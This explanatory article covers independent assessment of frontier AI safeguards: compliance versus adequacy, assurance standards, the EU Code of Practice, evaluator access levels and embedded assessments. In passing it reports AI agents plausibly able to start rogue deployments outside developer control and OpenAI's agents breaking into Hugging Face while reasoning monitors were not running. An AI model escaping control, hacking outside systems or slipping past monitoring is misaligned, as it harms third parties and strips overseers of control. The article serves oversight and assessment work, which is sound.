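# Independent assessment of whether AI risk evaluations and mitigation measures are adequate

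## What an independent adequacy assessment is

In an independent adequacy assessment, people outside an AI company examine whether the company has done enough about the dangers of its models. The companies concerned, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, train the most capable general-purpose AI systems, known as "frontier" models. Each company tests its own models, adds safeguards and decides for itself whether the remaining danger is tolerable. An assessor, which may be a nonprofit, a commercial auditor or a research group, checks part or all of that work and reports to others who have to rely on it.

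*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, describes the usual sequence before a release. An internal team first tests whether the model crosses a capability threshold, for instance whether it could substantially help someone build a biological weapon. If it does, the developer applies mitigations, which are measures that lower risk, such as training the model to refuse, filtering inputs and outputs, monitoring, and limiting who gets access. The team then measures how well the mitigations work. Finally, the developer decides whether the residual risk, the risk that remains with the mitigations in place, is acceptable for further training or for release.

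That last decision is a different kind of task from measuring. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the same division in established risk management. Risk analysis gathers information on how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, while risk evaluation compares the result with criteria that the organisation set beforehand. Even when the analysis gets every fact right, the evaluation can still be wrong because the organisation chose the wrong criteria or never set any.

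In principle, an outsider can check all of this. An assessor can rerun the capability tests or run different ones, and can test the mitigations by attacking them. The developer still decides whether to release the model, but an assessor can review the reasoning behind that decision and judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion. The Frontier Model Forum says that outside assessment complements a developer's internal processes and does not replace them.

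### Compliance, effectiveness and adequacy

Suppose a developer publishes a safety framework, a policy on which risks it tests for and how it responds. In it, the developer promises that whenever a model could help a novice produce a dangerous pathogen, a filter will screen every conversation and block requests for such help. The developer builds the filter and releases the model.

Whether the developer kept its promise is a matter of compliance, and an assessor needs hardly any knowledge of biology to check it. The assessor would read the configuration and logs to see whether the filter ran on every product from the day of release or whether, for example, the version for business customers went without it for a month.

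Effectiveness is whether the filter works. To measure it, the assessor has to try to get past the filter with plain requests, disguised requests, and requests spread over a long conversation, and count how many get through. For example, the filter might stop 98 of every 100 attempts.

The count alone cannot settle whether blocking 98 in 100 attempts is adequate for the risk. If each attempt had an independent 2 per cent chance of getting past the filter, someone who made 35 attempts would have roughly even odds of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.51), and after 100 attempts the chance would be about 87 per cent. If the developer closed the account after three attempts, the chance would drop to about 6 per cent, at least until the person opened another account. Real attempts are not independent, because people learn from each refusal, so a patient attacker would probably do better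 than this. Adequacy also depends on how many people try, whether one answer is of any use without the many that would have to follow it, how much the model adds to what a good library offers, and how many people could die. Someone must also have set an acceptance criterion, which states how much of this risk is too much. Without one, an assessor can describe the risk but has no standard for judging whether it is acceptable.

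A developer can keep its commitments and still have inadequate safeguards, or break them without making the public much less safe. For example, a developer that promised a weak filter and installed it has complied, but the public may be no safer. If a developer forgot to turn on a good filter it had promised, it has broken its commitment, but the lapse has little effect on safety when the model is too weak to help anyone cause harm.

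Compliance is by far the easiest of these to check, and experience beyond frontier AI suggests that outside reviews come to focus on it. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to undergo independent audits, which cover the algorithms that recommend and moderate content. Brown (2026), in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, recalls that most of the requirements were procedural: whether the platform had a risk process, kept proper documentation and followed its stated policies. The big accounting firms could check these. But there were few criteria for assessing how the algorithms behaved, so each firm had to construct its own. Brown's company, BABL AI, sells AI audits and lobbied for the approach that the European Commission took, so he has an interest in saying that the framework held up. That interest is less likely to explain his admission that the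 auditors were unready on the technical side.

Audits under the most detailed proposal for frontier developers could also end up checking compliance rather than adequacy. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes that auditors verify a company's claims about safety and security, and evaluate its systems and practices against its own policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice. Auditing a company against its own policies is a compliance check, however deep the auditor's access. The audit assesses adequacy only to the extent that the regulations or best practice set a defensible level of acceptable risk.

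### Roles and degrees of assurance

Accountants already have names for the parties to this kind of examination. The names come from *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) standard for assurance on matters other than historical financial information, such as a sustainability report or a statement of compliance with a law. Brown thinks AI assessors should adopt the standard instead of devising their own rules, but its vocabulary is useful even if they don't.

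For the filter, the developer is the responsible party, meaning it answers for the thing under examination. The measurer or evaluator is whoever measured the filter, most likely the developer's own safety team. The assessor, which IAASB calls the practitioner, is the independent party that gathers evidence and states a conclusion. The engaging party commissions the work. It may be the developer, but IAASB also allows for a legislature or the readers of the report. The intended users are those readers, perhaps a regulator, an insurer or the public. ICAEW's *three party relationship*, guidance from the chartered accountants' institute of England and Wales, lists only the responsible party, users and practitioner. One organisation can fill several roles. For example, a developer may own the filter, measure it and commission the assessor.

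The criteria are the benchmarks an assessor measures against. Brown says they must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. "The filter is safe" is too vague to assess. An assessor could check whether the filter blocks at least 99 in 100 attempts from a specified test set, in every product, but that criterion would still fail on relevance if the test set contained only clumsy attempts.

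The IAASB distinguishes attestation engagements from direct engagements. In an attestation engagement, someone else has done the measuring, and the assessor concludes whether the resulting information is free from material misstatement. A review of the developer's report on its filter would be of this type. In a direct engagement, the assessor measures the filter.

Either can aim at reasonable or limited assurance, which differ in how much risk the assessor accepts of approving information that is materially wrong. For reasonable assurance, the assessor reduces that risk to an acceptably low level and states its conclusion in positive form, for example that the developer's figure of 98 in 100 is right. For limited assurance, the assessor does less work and accepts more risk of error. It may rely on staff interviews and summary statistics, test fewer items, and perhaps leave the controls untested.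 It then states its conclusion in negative form, that nothing has come to its attention to suggest that the figure is materially wrong. A hurried reader may confuse the two conclusions. Even reasonable assurance is not certainty, because assessors sample, use judgement and work largely from evidence that is persuasive rather than conclusive.

Under IAASB's guidance, people relying on a conclusion need more assurance when the consequences of its being wrong are graver, which is a reason to seek reasonable rather than limited assurance for a biological-weapons filter. Criteria that are unsuitable for reasonable assurance are also unsuitable for limited assurance, so an assessor cannot make up for a missing acceptance criterion by offering only limited assurance. An assessor can give separate conclusions on different aspects of the filter, such as reasonable assurance that it ran in every product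 and limited assurance on how often it fails. Limited assurance on the failure rate is difficult at present because, as Brown points out, an AI system's outputs vary from run to run, unlike financial statements, and assurance practitioners have not agreed on how many runs make a sufficient sample.

### The forms an assessment takes

Assessments of frontier models go by different names from the ones accountants use. The main forms differ in the material available to the assessor, and so in what the assessor could find out about the filter.

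| Form | What the assessor works from | What it can establish about the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Outside model testing | The model, with or without its safeguards | How often dangerous requests get through |
| Review of methods or of a report | The developer's test designs, results and written argument | Whether the developer's evidence supports its conclusion |
| Compliance review | Records, the developer's policy, the law | Whether the filter ran where the developer promised |
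| Audit | Non-public evidence on the company's systems, security and decisions | Whether the company's claims are true and its practice meets a standard |
| Embedded assessment | Internal systems, data and staff, from inside the company | Any of the above, within the agreed scope |
| Rating from public documents | Published policies and reports | Whether the developer has promised a filter and disclosed its tests |

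According to Brundage and colleagues, most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly accessible products, which rarely show the exact conditions of a test or whether a developer softened or withheld a bad result. When developers do give assessors access to internal files, they mostly do so under one-off contracts, and they can influence the assessment's timing, scope and publication.

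METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own, has worked in several of these forms. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists its model tests. METR ran most of them in partnership with a developer, but it tested the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies. METR's *Featured Research* lists an October 2025 review of the methodology behind OpenAI's gpt-oss models and three reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that the risk from its models is at a stated level. It also lists an attack exercise against Anthropic's internal monitoring and an investigation of a hacking incident.

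The forms also overlap. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week exercise that is an embedded assessment, because the research group's staff work on site, and a review of methods, because they assess the scope and quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests (tests for behaviour such as deception).

The Frontier Model Forum sorts outside work by its function. Confirmation checks whether the developer's own approach was sound. For the filter, an assessor might repeat the developer's test with the same prompts and scoring (replication), ask whether the prompts cover the steps that are hard for a weapon-maker or just general microbiology (methodology review), or trace the argument from test results to the decision to release (holistic review). In robustness work, the assessor instead chooses its own methods or attacks the filter as a criminal would, for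 example by gradually getting around it over many turns of conversation. Supplementation gives the developer expertise it lacks, as when a biosecurity specialist designs a test for the developer's internal use.

The Forum acknowledges that confirmation and robustness work have different weaknesses. A methodology review cannot catch errors that appear only when the test runs. A holistic review relies on documents that describe the intended design, which may not match the filter in operation. Adversarial testing depends heavily on the testers' skill, and the worst attack may surface only after release. Breaking the filter also does not show that the break matters, since that depends on the rest of the developer's case. An adequacy verdict therefore needs both kinds of work, though the Forum suggests that targeted confirmation may be enough for models far from any threshold and that models near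 or past one might benefit from both.

Supplementation may not belong in this group. IAASB would count most of it as consulting, which is work for the use and benefit of the client, and not as assurance. Real programmes already blur this boundary. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the interpretability company Goodfire will examine OpenAI's models during training with OpenAI's own researchers as the "primary audience", although Goodfire will also publish findings.

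### From the GPT-4 tests to the promises of September 2026

METR's list of evaluations begins on 17 March 2023, with OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. Outside testing of this kind spread, but it usually came late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) reports that until recently assessors often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for severe risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds. Outsiders could then check a developer against its published framework, though each developer wrote its own.

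The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, moved part of this towards law. The AI Act of 2024 places duties on every company that offers a general-purpose model on the European market, and further duties on those whose models pose "systemic risk", a status it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of those models must evaluate them, assess and mitigate the risks, and report serious incidents. The Act gives little detail on how to do this, so the Code supplies it. Signing the Code is voluntary. Signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while companies that decline to sign, as Meta did in July 2025, must show compliance by other means. Under the Code's safety and security chapter, which applies only to providers of models with systemic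 risk, signatories commit to set criteria for acceptable risk, judge their models against them and, with some exceptions, bring in independent external evaluators. California and New York have since passed laws of their own.

Outside work then moved beyond single models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered the internal use of AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with more non-public information and editorial independence than earlier engagements had allowed. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, in which they would run outside their developer's control, but not the means to make them highly robust. In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research argues that no test of a final version could have caught the problem, because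 it arose much earlier in development. Apollo was moving into embedded work when it wrote this, but its point about timing holds regardless.

In September, frontier companies committed to give outside evaluators employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment, as Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) records. Anthropic and OpenAI also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the pledge's terms as partnership with independent external auditors or evaluators, and announces that a METR team has begun work with employee-like access. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Within two days, Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers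 worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported safety researchers' complaints that the scopes were narrow and fell well short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

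## The standard against which adequacy is judged

Assessors can look at the same filter and the same test results and still disagree about whether the filter is adequate, because they may be using different standards. One assessor may pass the filter because it does what the developer promised in its own safety framework, while another finds that it falls short of best practice or the state of the art at other companies. A third may set a limit on residual risk and estimate that too many attacks would still succeed. A fourth may accept the filter because the model is no more dangerous than one already on sale and accepted as safe. Nobody else can check the verdict unless the assessor names the standard.

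### The developer's own framework

A published safety framework is the easiest standard to apply, because the text already exists and the developer has agreed to it. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) report that twelve companies had published frameworks by May 2025. They propose that outsiders check whether each company follows its framework, and leave the framework's adequacy to a separate review.

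A compliance review can show that a developer ran the tests it promised on schedule and applied the safeguards the results required. It can also find lapses that management missed, since employees sometimes tell a reviewer things they have not told their managers. Homewood and colleagues expect reviews to improve compliance too, because people tend to perform better when they expect an audit. Their evidence comes from other industries.

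A compliance review cannot show whether a developer's commitments were worth making, and many commitments are too loose for an outsider to tell whether the developer kept them. Under Anthropic's 2025 framework, for example, the company "may also solicit external expert input" before its final decisions, so it could comply without consulting any outside experts. OpenAI called the risk thresholds in its first framework speculative and expected to keep refining them. Homewood and colleagues warn that reviewing commitments like these can become a box-ticking exercise.

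One remedy they discuss is to translate the framework into a list of specific controls and check whether each is in place. But whoever writes the list decides what the promise meant, and a generous reading can make a weak promise easy to satisfy. They also suggest that reviewers list the commitments that were too vague to check. This is probably as close as a compliance review comes to judging adequacy, since a promise too vague to break cannot reduce risk.

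The reviewer can also misjudge compliance itself. Homewood and colleagues point to reviewers who want to keep a large client, and employees who stay silent because they fear retaliation or their pay depends on a release going ahead.

The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU's Code of Practice (European Commission, 2025) commits signatories to reassess their frameworks at least every twelve months, and sooner if they have reason to think something has gone wrong. They must assess both whether they followed the framework and whether its measures suit the risks, including those they expect over the next year. Developers carry out this assessment themselves, so an outsider who wants to rely on it still needs a standard from elsewhere.

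### Best practice and the state of the art

An assessor who finds the framework too weak or too vague can judge measures against what the field knows how to do, using three terms defined in the Code's glossary. A measure is "appropriate" if it is "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or mitigating systemic risk, whether it is best practice, state of the art or something more innovative. "Best practice" means the methods that providers of systemic-risk models accept as the ones that "best assess and mitigate systemic risks at any given point in time". The "state of the art" is "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice".

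Best practice depends on what providers accept, so the companies under assessment collectively set the standard. If none of them looks for dangerous requests split across several accounts, an assessor using this standard cannot fault one company for failing to do so. The state of the art also includes research from outside the companies, but the assessor then has to decide which research counts. A detection method that worked once, on a small model in a university laboratory, might be at the forefront or might just be untested.

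The Code leans towards the more demanding term, "state of the art". Signatories recognise that appropriate measures will "often" have to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. They commit outright to the state of the art for model evaluations, risk modelling and elicitation (drawing out the most a model can do). They also record why they relied on a particular practice, and the EU's AI Office can ask to see that record. An assessor who had it could at least challenge the developer's reasons.

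Even the best method available may not be good enough. In announcing version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) cites a report by the research organisation RAND on protecting model weights, the files that make up a trained model. According to RAND, security that could stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". A developer could therefore have the best security in the industry and still be unable to stop such an attacker from stealing its model. Whether that security is adequate depends on how bad the theft would be and how much of that risk is tolerable.

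Whether a mitigation is "appropriate" depends on its purpose. Under the Code, that purpose is to make the risks acceptable, so even a state-of-the-art filter is not appropriate if it leaves an unacceptable risk. But an assessor can only conclude that a mitigation is inappropriate on this ground if someone has said what risk is acceptable.

### A limit on residual risk

In some industries, regulators have set numerical thresholds for acceptable risk. Ziosi and colleagues give the example of US aviation, where failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not occur more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between such thresholds, safety engineers apply the ALARP principle, which requires the operator to make the risk as low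 as reasonably practicable.

Frontier developers mostly use capability thresholds instead. Ziosi and colleagues point out that these thresholds capture whether harm is possible but tend to leave out what makes it likely, such as how many people want to cause it. Unless a threshold is linked to a particular harm, it is also hard to say how strong the safeguards need to be.

Commitment 4 of the Code requires more, though it lets signatories decide how much risk is acceptable. For each systemic risk, they must define measurable tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one tier above anything the model has reached. Signatories may use other criteria where tiers do not suit a risk, but not for the four risks the Code specifies: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. They must also explain why meeting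 the criteria makes each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. If a risk is not acceptable, they may not proceed with developing, selling or using the model until they have mitigated the risk further and reassessed it as acceptable.

The developer must also leave a safety margin that allows for capabilities that improve after the assessment, tests that failed to bring out everything the model could do, the past accuracy of similar assessments, and mitigations that someone might get around. The Code requires the margin to be "appropriate" but doesn't specify its size. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often leave it out of their frameworks.

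The reason for a margin is easier to see with the residual risk written out as a product:

residual risk = attempts per year × chance of success without mitigations × (1 − mitigation effectiveness)

This gives the expected number of harmful successes in a year. Multiplying that number by the average severity of a success, measured, for instance, in deaths, gives the expected harm.

In an invented case, 100 people a year try to misuse a model. Without mitigations, each would have a 2 per cent chance of succeeding, and the mitigations stop 90 per cent of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. The residual risk is 100 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.2 harmful successes a year, or one every five years on average. If the mitigations stop only 70 per cent, the residual risk is 100 × 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.6 a year. An acceptance criterion of 0.5 a year puts the cutoff at 75 per cent, so the developer passes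 at 90 per cent and fails at 70.

If the tests cannot distinguish 90 per cent from 70, they have not settled whether the mitigations are adequate. The assessor has to compare the pessimistic end of the risk estimate, here 0.6, with the limit of 0.5, and conclude that the developer has not shown its mitigations to be adequate. An assessor who instead averaged the risk across the two figures, treating them as equally likely, would get 0.4 and pass the developer, despite an even chance that the true risk was over the limit.

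Assessors must also decide how pessimistic to be. Suppose the number of attempts could be anything from 50 to 200 and the unmitigated chance of success anything from 1 to 4 per cent, with effectiveness still between 70 and 90 per cent. The residual risk then lies between 0.05 and 2.4 harmful successes a year, a range of almost fifty to one. All three factors are unlikely to be at their worst at once, and an assessor who always assumed they were would fail almost any model. The acceptance criterion should therefore state the level of confidence required, for example no more than a 1 in 20 chance that the risk exceeds the limit.

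Assessors can also enter the wrong figure for effectiveness in the formula. The share of test prompts that a filter blocks is the wrong figure because one person may send dozens of prompts in a single attempt. The share of all attempts that it stops is also wrong if the people most able to cause harm are the best at getting past it. Suppose ten of the 100 people are experts with a 20 per cent chance each, and the other ninety have no realistic chance. Without mitigations there would still be two successes a year. A filter that stops 95 per cent of the novices and half of the experts stops about 90 per cent of all attempts. It leaves one harmful success a year, five times the 0.2 that an assessor would get by entering 90 per cent.

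Figures like these can hide uncertainty behind false precision, as Ziosi and colleagues warn of risk scores. The Code lets developers estimate risk in words instead, such as "moderate" or "critical". But if a developer rates its residual risk as moderate, and its criterion is no worse than moderate, an assessor learns very little about what would have made it fail. A rough numerical range at least shows which assumption the verdict depends on.

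Even an assessor with good numbers for each risk has to decide how to combine them. If a model carried four separate risks of 0.2 harmful successes a year, each would pass a limit of 0.5, but the total would be 0.8. Addition works only if the harms are similarly severe, and a cyberattack on a hospital is hard to put on the same scale as a pandemic. The Code requires a judgement on overall risk but gives no method for reaching one. According to Ziosi and colleagues, developers' frameworks mostly leave the question out or deal with it only implicitly.

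### Comparison with a model already accepted as safe

A developer can avoid estimating a new model's absolute risk by arguing that it is no riskier than one already in use. European transport regulation similarly requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as existing ones. Appendix 2 of the Code sets out a test for AI models.

The developer first needs a safe reference model. The model must either have been on the market before the Commission published the Code in July 2025, or have gone through the full risk assessment, had its risks found acceptable, and been reported to the AI Office. The developer must also know enough about how the model works and what safeguards it has, and there must be no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

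The new model can then count as "similarly safe or safer" for a given risk if it meets three conditions:

- The developer does not foresee any materially different way in which the harm could come about.
- On lightweight benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, the new model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
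- No known difference in capabilities, behaviour or safeguards could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and the developer has no other reason to think the risk has gone up.

A model that meets these conditions does not need independent external evaluators for that risk, so the developer's own comparison decides whether outsiders test the model. The terms "material", "negligible" and "minor" require judgment, and the Code asks only for a margin wide enough to cover measurement error and gaps in the developer's knowledge of the reference model. An outside assessor could start by checking the choice of benchmarks, since two models may score the same on an easy test but differ considerably on a hard one.

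The reference model may not deserve the trust placed in it. A model released before July 2025 can qualify without having passed the Code's assessment, as long as nobody has good grounds to think it dangerous. Such grounds may be missing only because nobody examined the model closely. If a reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete every step the newer model skipped.

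Comparative standards can also let risk accumulate. If a standard allows each model to be 5 per cent riskier than the one before, the tenth successor can be about 63 per cent riskier than the original. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic and find it more likely because developers use different baselines, including human performance, their own earlier models and competitors' models. Homewood and colleagues note that Meta and OpenAI define acceptable risk partly by what competitors have released, so one company's lapse can loosen the standard for the others. The Code partly guards against this by requiring newer reference models to have passed a full assessment.

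### Developers writing their own exam

The developer helps set each of the four standards an assessor might use. It writes the framework, helps decide what counts as best practice, sets its own acceptance criteria under the Code and picks the reference model. The objection is that this lets a company set the standard it is judged against and relax that standard if it becomes too hard to meet.

The best-documented case is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels by capability, with stricter safeguards at each higher level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* (2026) quotes the original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's progress outran its ability to comply with the safety procedures. In *Anthropic announcing our updated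 Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the company repeated that it would not train or deploy models without "adequate safeguards". An assessor could have held Anthropic to that commitment, although the policy itself defined "adequate".

Anthropic (2026) also keeps a public log of changes to the policy, which shows how a developer can move its own standard in small steps. In October 2024 the company reported that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. Some of its tests had also lacked basic elicitation techniques. In May 2025, the month it first activated its third-level safeguards, it narrowed the security standard for that level so it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said, among other reasons for the longer interval, that rushing makes tests worse, and it called the security change minor.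 A reviewer who checked only compliance with the latest version would have missed this history.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the February 2026 rewrite the policy's most significant update yet. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. Its plans now include public goals that Anthropic will grade itself on but says are not "hard commitments". PC Gamer reports that the commitment to pause is gone. In April, Anthropic added a clarification that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, and said this had also been true under version 3.0.

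Anthropic gives three reasons for the change. Its tests could not show clearly whether models had crossed the thresholds, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company might be unable to put the safeguards for the highest levels in place alone. It could have defined those safeguards so that they were easy to comply with, but it thought this would betray the intent of the policy. The new version adds regular risk reports and, in some circumstances, outside review of them. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), welcomes the honesty but objects that releases now depend on arguments that seem reasonable to Anthropic itself.

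Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), replies that the company could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions specifically warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. One commenter in the post's LessWrong discussion disagrees, saying that the old policy came across as unconditional and that employees never described it as depending on what other companies did. For an assessor, Karnofsky's reply does little to answer the exam objection. If a company may withdraw a commitment when it becomes burdensome, the commitment is a poor measure of whether the company's safeguards are enough, even if the company was open about that from the start.

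Outsiders could set the standard instead, but the main argument against doing so now is that it would be premature. Anthropic's experience with biological risk supports this. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing does not establish that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous, partly because more capable models were available by the time such studies finished. A regulator that had set a threshold in 2023 would have met the same problem and might have been slower to revise it. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter raised a similar concern about the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ computing operations. They had written the chapter with 5 to 15 companies in mind, and they thought the threshold, though perhaps reasonable when the AI Act passed,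 could cover hundreds of models within a few years.

This is a good reason not to fix tests or capability thresholds for long, but a weaker reason not to fix a limit on harm. A limit of one harmful success in a hundred years means the same thing whatever the tests look like, and outsiders could set it while leaving developers to decide how best to show that they meet it. Some developers, however, might be unable to show this. Anthropic could not make a strong case in either direction on biology, and an assessor who compared the pessimistic end of its estimate with a strict limit would probably have had to fail it. Whoever sets such a limit would have to be willing to hold back a model that nobody had proved dangerous.

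Even without a fixed limit, outsiders don't have to accept the developer's criteria. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025) reproduces the Code's stated objectives, under which following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act. A signatory therefore cannot treat its own acceptance criteria as final. An assessor of Anthropic can also use the company's recommendations for the industry, which list the mitigations that Anthropic believes would manage the risks adequately if every developer adopted them. Anthropic has said that its risk reports will address the gaps between those recommendations and its current measures. An assessor could ask how much risk each gap leaves.

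## What the assessor is allowed to see

An assessor can judge only what the developer lets it examine, whatever standard it uses. An assessor with access only to a public chatbot could get past its biological-weapons filter and so show that the filter fails. To show that the filter is adequate, the assessor would also need to know what the model could do without the filter, which products the filter covers, and whether the live system matches its documentation.

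### From the public product to the model's internals

An assessor who gets dangerous instructions from a product on sale can conclude that other customers could get them too, but one who gets none cannot conclude that the model lacks the knowledge. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that a released product's safeguards hide what the model can do, and that limits on the number of queries can leave an assessor with too little data. For example, a model that gives a dangerous answer once in every 100 attempts on average has about a 5 per cent chance of giving none in 300 attempts (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A bad result from a product already on sale also comes too late to stop its release.

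Before release, a developer can instead give the assessor access to a version without mitigations. This might be a "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, with the input and output filters switched off. Some developers also show the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. The assessor can then tell whether the model scored low on a biology test because it lacked the knowledge or because it refused to answer. By running the same prompts with the filter on and off, the assessor can also estimate how much protection the filter adds. Testers call this black-box access because they see only the model's inputs and outputs. Their results depend on which prompts they think of, so they cannot conclude that an ability they failed to find does not exist. Charnock and colleagues note that black-box methods have proved unreliable for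 finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that only a particular input sets off.

With grey-box access, an assessor can train the model further on its own data and read some of the values inside it. The most useful of these may be the log-probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. An assessor who can read them can therefore calculate how likely the model is to give a particular dangerous answer. If the probability were 1 in 10,000, someone with black-box access would need about 30,000 samples for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the answer at least once. But the calculation covers only that exact wording, and the same answer could be phrased in many other ways.

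White-box access also lets an assessor read and change everything the network computes, retrain it towards any goal, and examine the filters directly. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which such methods uncovered dangerous abilities that prompting had missed. With this access, an assessor can much better estimate the most the model could do for a skilled attacker. But this access doesn't show whether the developer runs the filters in every product, or what the developer's staff let the model do inside the company.

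### Three access levels for the Code of Practice

The EU's Code requires signatories to give external evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time, but gives little detail about what kind of access is appropriate. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels, each defined by how deeply evaluators can access the model and how much information they receive about it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Where it might suit |
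|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal, such as a list of mitigations and yes-or-no statements about internal test results | A minor update, or a model with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial, such as test methods, sample sizes and measured filter performance | A significant jump in capabilities |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive, such as full test reports, transcripts and a breakdown of the training data | A step change in capabilities, or a release that depends on the results |

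At AL1, the assessor must trust the developer's own testing almost entirely. In one evaluation, OpenAI gave METR a statement that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. An assessor can repeat a statement like that but cannot check it. At AL2, the assessor can spot a test that was too small or badly designed, but must assume the developer reported the scores correctly. At AL3, the assessor can read the transcripts and see whether a low score reflects a limit of the model or a poor test, but still relies on the developer to provide all of them.

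Charnock and colleagues match AL1 to what the Code calls best practice, AL2 to the state of the art and AL3 to "more innovative" processes. This mapping is their own interpretation, and they expect the standards to change. It would give assessors an argument against accepting AL1, because signatories commit to state-of-the-art model evaluations. An assessor offered only black-box access (AL1) could reasonably ask why external evaluations should meet a lower standard.

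Deeper access is of limited use to assessors who don't have time to use it. The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5. In a week, evaluators can run tests they already have and find obvious weaknesses, but they can seldom design new tests or fix ones that failed.

### Company records, staff and live systems

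To judge what the developer does with its model, an assessor needs to read documents and talk to staff. For its review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report, METR drew on existing internal materials, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Such evidence can support the conclusion that the developer's argument follows from the facts it had, but it cannot establish that the records are complete, because the developer selects them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, for example, assessed a section that relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal test suites and a survey of how staff used models. METR had seen some of it through other work, but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out of the report.

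A METR study published on 5 November 2026 shows more clearly how much an assessor can learn from records and interviews. For 11 weeks Anthropic shared data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and let METR interview its staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos avanzan al doble de velocidad* (2026), METR concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier rate, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to the use of AI, but with a lot of uncertainty, and treated employees' estimates of their own productivity as very weak evidence. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most useful, so readers have to trust METR on much of this.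 ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post in which Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions by arguing that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up could help others go faster.

Even accurate records can mislead. OpenAI had reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1 per cent of internal traffic. But *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's monitors of models' reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity tests from which its agents attacked Hugging Face. An assessor with access to the live system can run test activity through it and see what it catches. This shows whether the safeguards worked against that activity on that date, but not whether they will work next month, because developers keep changing their models and the models'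 tools and permissions.

### How much an auditor takes on trust

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that show how much an auditor has to rely on what the company tells them, whereas accountants grade assurance as reasonable or limited.

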